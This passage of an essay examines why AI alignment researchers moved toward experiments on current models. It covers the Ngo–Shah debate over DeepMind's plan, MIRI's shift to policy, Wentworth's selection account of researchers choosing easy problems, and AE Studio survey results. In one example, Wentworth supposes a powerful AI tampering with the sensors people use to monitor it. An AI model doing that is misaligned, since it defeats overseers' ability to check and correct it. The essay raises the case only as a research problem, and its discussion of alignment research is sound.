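In the discussion of the DeepMind post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole style of reasoning. He thinks that asking which work will have the most impact, or produce results within ten years, steers people away from important science. He suggested that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest breakthroughs will help. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world, especially before he invented it, and requiring every plan to work within ten years would have made him anxious and narrow.

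This objection to using a deadline to choose research also bears on the team's use of feedback. The team advises researchers who are following their curiosity to stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that can test what they think they have found. If they can't find one, the team says they should generally move on. Someone in the early stages of developing a deep theory might not find such a task for years.

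The team had anticipated some of this. They accept that undirected science may produce the most important insights and want part of the field to pursue it, though they disagree about how large a part. They describe the two weeks as a point for deciding whether to continue, and allow longer when experiments are slow, as in designing new architectures. But they think researchers persist with unproductive ideas too often, and that too many people choose curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it.

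Ngo also complained that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve alignment, and that many people seemed to be aiming to write a really persuasive memo for politicians. He later said that this complaint was not mainly about the DeepMind team. Rohin Shah, lead author of DeepMind's April 2025 plan, replied that many people think a series of partial measures can reduce the risk substantially.

Later in the exchange, Ngo said he wanted work closer to science than to engineering, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He thought engineering could reduce the risk only with luck, and could also do harm. Shah agreed that any particular project might backfire, but expected engineering work to help a good deal overall.

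Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent. In a complicated situation, Shah expects the chance of success to follow an S-shaped curve as efforts improve. On a logistic curve, the gain from a small improvement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current chance of success. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1 percent. Someone who thinks humanity's chances are middling should therefore expect many ordinary improvements to be worth making. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as a 70 percent chance that things will almost certainly go well and a 30 percent chance that they will almost certainly go badly, with little anyone can do in either case.

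Ngo and Shah disagree about whether partial improvements add up, and they could do so even if they agreed about when AGI will arrive and how much experiments reveal. A researcher who thinks partial improvements do add up has a reason to join a team like DeepMind's that doesn't depend on short timelines or experimental feedback. Ngo also thinks the growing prominence of effective altruism may have turned his generation away from aiming at scientific breakthroughs, although he expects the full story to be more complicated.

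### What MIRI did when it thought time was short

MIRI is a useful test case because its staff have taken short timelines seriously for years and its research has changed direction several times. If believing in short timelines were enough to make researchers experiment on current systems, MIRI should have moved towards that work.

MIRI expected AGI soon but became more pessimistic about technical research. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, its researchers expected AGI in a median of 9 years, or around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. In the strategy update that followed, MIRI continued to fund some technical research but had become more doubtful that it would succeed unless governments first gave the field more time. MIRI later wrote in its newsletter that it had grown relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development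 for a very long time. By the end of the year, it thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend that development.

The DeepMind team also wanted results within about ten years, and it chose to run experiments. It and MIRI differ mainly over the last premise of the short-timelines argument, that work on present systems can help in time. MIRI thinks that humanity's technical understanding is far below what aligning a smarter-than-human system would require, and that most of the field works on questions that don't address the central difficulties. On that view, even an experiment that gives a clear answer within a month may not help.

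MIRI's move doesn't isolate the effect of timelines, however, because MIRI had both less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope for political action. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made them think AGI might need few new ideas. People outside the field also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

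The second cause seems to explain much of the change, since pessimism about technical work had not produced the new strategy by itself. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone, yet MIRI spent that year and the next looking for other plans and supporting research on a smaller scale. It made policy a priority in 2023, when politicians and the public had begun to listen.

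Some of that pessimism didn't depend on timelines either. Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. That view would be a reason to avoid alignment research even if AGI were fifty years away.

In the discussion of MIRI's update, a commenter who seems to have been speaking for MIRI said that their support for government intervention depended heavily on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. Another commenter rejected that premise. They thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches and many of those shared the same assumptions. They also pointed out that great conceptual advances have often come suddenly, as Einstein's did. They wanted more people to develop their own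 theories, so even a ten-year horizon did not lead them to favor policy or experiments.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented from the strategy in a note to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted it to hire more people for empirical work. One of her main reasons was that government advisers, regulators and the heads of AI companies lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by evidence, for taking the risk seriously. A researcher who is already sure of the danger might run experiments for this purpose, to convince others rather than to correct her own mistakes. Ngo's complaint about persuasive memos concerns the same motive, which Thiergart regards as a good one.

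### The people who stay

In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth gives neither argument much credit for the field's direction. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most of the field works on easy problems rather than ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

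His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice looks for a way to get a model to reveal what it knows, even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on governance. Bob studies debate between AI systems and soon has some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress and his funders can see it, so he continues. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob's results make catastrophe less likely.

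This effect could be strong even if nobody changed their mind about timelines or feedback. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year half of those on the hard problem leave, compared with a tenth of those on the easy one. After four years, about 6 people remain on the hard problem and 66 on the easy one, so 91 percent of those left are working on the easy problem.

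Wentworth thinks AI companies choose among theories in a similar way. He describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two experts. One believes alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other holds a view that, if read loosely, could be taken to permit racing. The executive adopts the second view as company policy, and perhaps sincerely believes it.

He adds a psychological explanation, because selection can't account for newcomers who choose easy problems from the start. A third researcher, Carol, notices that a powerful AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, perhaps that her work will at least help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder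 problem. On this account, her stated reason is little evidence of why she made the choice.

That makes the account hard to test, since it can fit any reason a researcher offers. Wentworth openly assumes its starting point, that most researchers are looking under the streetlight, and says that refuting every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He also admits that, under his selection model, the easy problems might happen to be the right ones.

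One reviewer of the essay gave that possibility more weight, writing that much of what Wentworth criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose solving a hard problem would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a researcher has a 1 percent chance of solving it. Her expected contribution is 0.1 points. If solving an easier problem would cut the risk by only 1 point but she has a 30 percent chance of success, her expected contribution is 0.3 points. She should choose the easier problem, and a funder would be right to reward her results. But if solving it would not reduce the risk, her effort is wasted. The dispute therefore depends on whether the easier results matter, which can't be determined from the number of people producing them.

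The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about some facts he could have checked, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. This criticism bears on Wentworth's account of recruitment, which blames university effective altruism clubs for bringing in students who can't make headway on hard problems. Another reviewer found the essay insightful, especially about recruitment and the tendency to turn away from hard problems, but thought good researchers could also do well by following their curiosity.

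If selection explains why researchers stay in a line of work, they should continue for as long as it produces visible results. Under the empirical-feedback argument, experiments should sometimes reveal mistakes that lead them to abandon work that still looks productive. DeepMind's team did this when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, so feedback seems to have changed what capable people did. They had secure jobs, though, and someone living on a short grant might have found it harder to report that their method was losing to a simpler one.

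The DeepMind team also thinks researchers are too fond of basic science, while Wentworth thinks they prefer quick results too much. Both may be right about the people they know. The team admits it is hard to tell whether too many people are working on ambitious reverse-engineering.

### Capable models and new jobs after 2022

Many researchers could not have been moved from one kind of alignment work to another, because they joined the field after capable language models arrived. In the spring of 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that only about 40 percent had been involved in the field for two years or more. The rest had joined since about the spring of 2022, and for most of their time in the field they could use chatbots that nobody had in 2016.

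The available jobs pushed researchers in the same direction. MIRI says that it kept its team for theoretical work on agents the same size in 2021 and 2022. It often told researchers and engineers who didn't fit its unusual niches to apply to Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models. So even an applicant drawn to MIRI by its theoretical work might end up doing experiments. Respondents to AE Studio's survey worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as at many small organisations. Jobs at the large companies can give researchers access to leading models and a lot of computing power, and Google DeepMind says that it considers these advantages when choosing projects.

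This doesn't make the empirical-feedback argument an excuse. Its second premise, that experiments on present systems provide a good check, was much weaker in 2016 than it is now, because the systems of the time could do so little. A researcher who ignored the argument then and accepted it in 2023 may have been right both times. The new models made experiments more useful and also created jobs running them.

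The effects of the two arguments are hard to separate because the models that allowed better alignment experiments also shortened many people's timelines. GPT-4 made AGI seem closer to some of MIRI's staff, and it was also a far better subject for alignment experiments than any earlier model. Comparing the field before and after its release would mix the two effects. It would be more informative to compare researchers whose timelines shortened equally but who gained access to good models at different times. If each group turned to experiments only when it got access, shorter timelines alone would not explain the change.

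### What surveys can show

AE Studio's survey asked about both timelines and research preferences. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. Other prosaic approaches came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment, with theoretical work last. Yet respondents generally did not expect AGI within five years.

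This counts against the simplest explanation, that most researchers chose present systems because they expected AGI almost immediately. It doesn't rule out the leverage argument, in which researchers focus on early AGI even though they think it unlikely. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, so the survey can't show how they weighed probability against leverage.

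The respondents also wrongly predicted that the alignment community would generally expect AGI within five years. A researcher asked why her colleagues run experiments might therefore say it is because of short timelines, which few of them have. Respondents were much better at predicting which kinds of research others found promising, perhaps because colleagues' work is easier to see than their beliefs about timelines.

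AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because they can make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress there in the short term. Like Wentworth's similar explanation, this is an interpretation, and AE Studio is itself interested in neglected approaches. It recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on two online forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible person, so the sample may differ from the wider field.

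AE Studio has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check whether people with shorter timelines preferred different research. Even a strong correlation would not show that short timelines led them to prefer it. Working with the latest models every day may instead have led some of them to expect AGI sooner.

No survey seems to have separated the two motives, but one could do so by having each researcher choose between a one-year experimental project and a ten-year theoretical one. Respondents would assume that the pay is equal, that they are equally good at both, and that either result would hold for AGI whenever it arrives. The survey would vary whether AGI is three or twenty years away, and whether mistakes in the theoretical project would be found every month or only at the end.

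Her four answers would form a pattern. The table shows five patterns for people who choose the experiments when AGI is near and theory gives slow feedback.

| AGI near, theory checked monthly | AGI late, theory checked at the end | AGI late, theory checked monthly | Most likely reason for choosing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Theory | Theory | The deadline |
| Theory | Experiments | Theory | Feedback |
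| Experiments | Experiments | Theory | Either one is enough |
| Theory | Theory | Theory | Both are needed |
| Experiments | Experiments | Experiments | Something else |

A survey that changed only one condition at a time would miss researchers for whom either reason is enough, possibly including the DeepMind team. They would still choose experiments if just one of these changed: AGI was further away, or theory was easy to check. Only a question that changed both conditions together would show that they relied on these reasons.

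People who see all four versions may try to make their answers consistent. The organisers could avoid this by giving each person one version at random, but they would then learn only the average answer to each version, not how any one person's answers vary between them. Hypothetical answers may also differ from what people do with their careers. The organisers could survey the same researchers every year and record their forecasts, projects, employers and which models they can use. If a researcher's forecast moved by ten years while their job stayed the same, the organisers could see whether their research changed.
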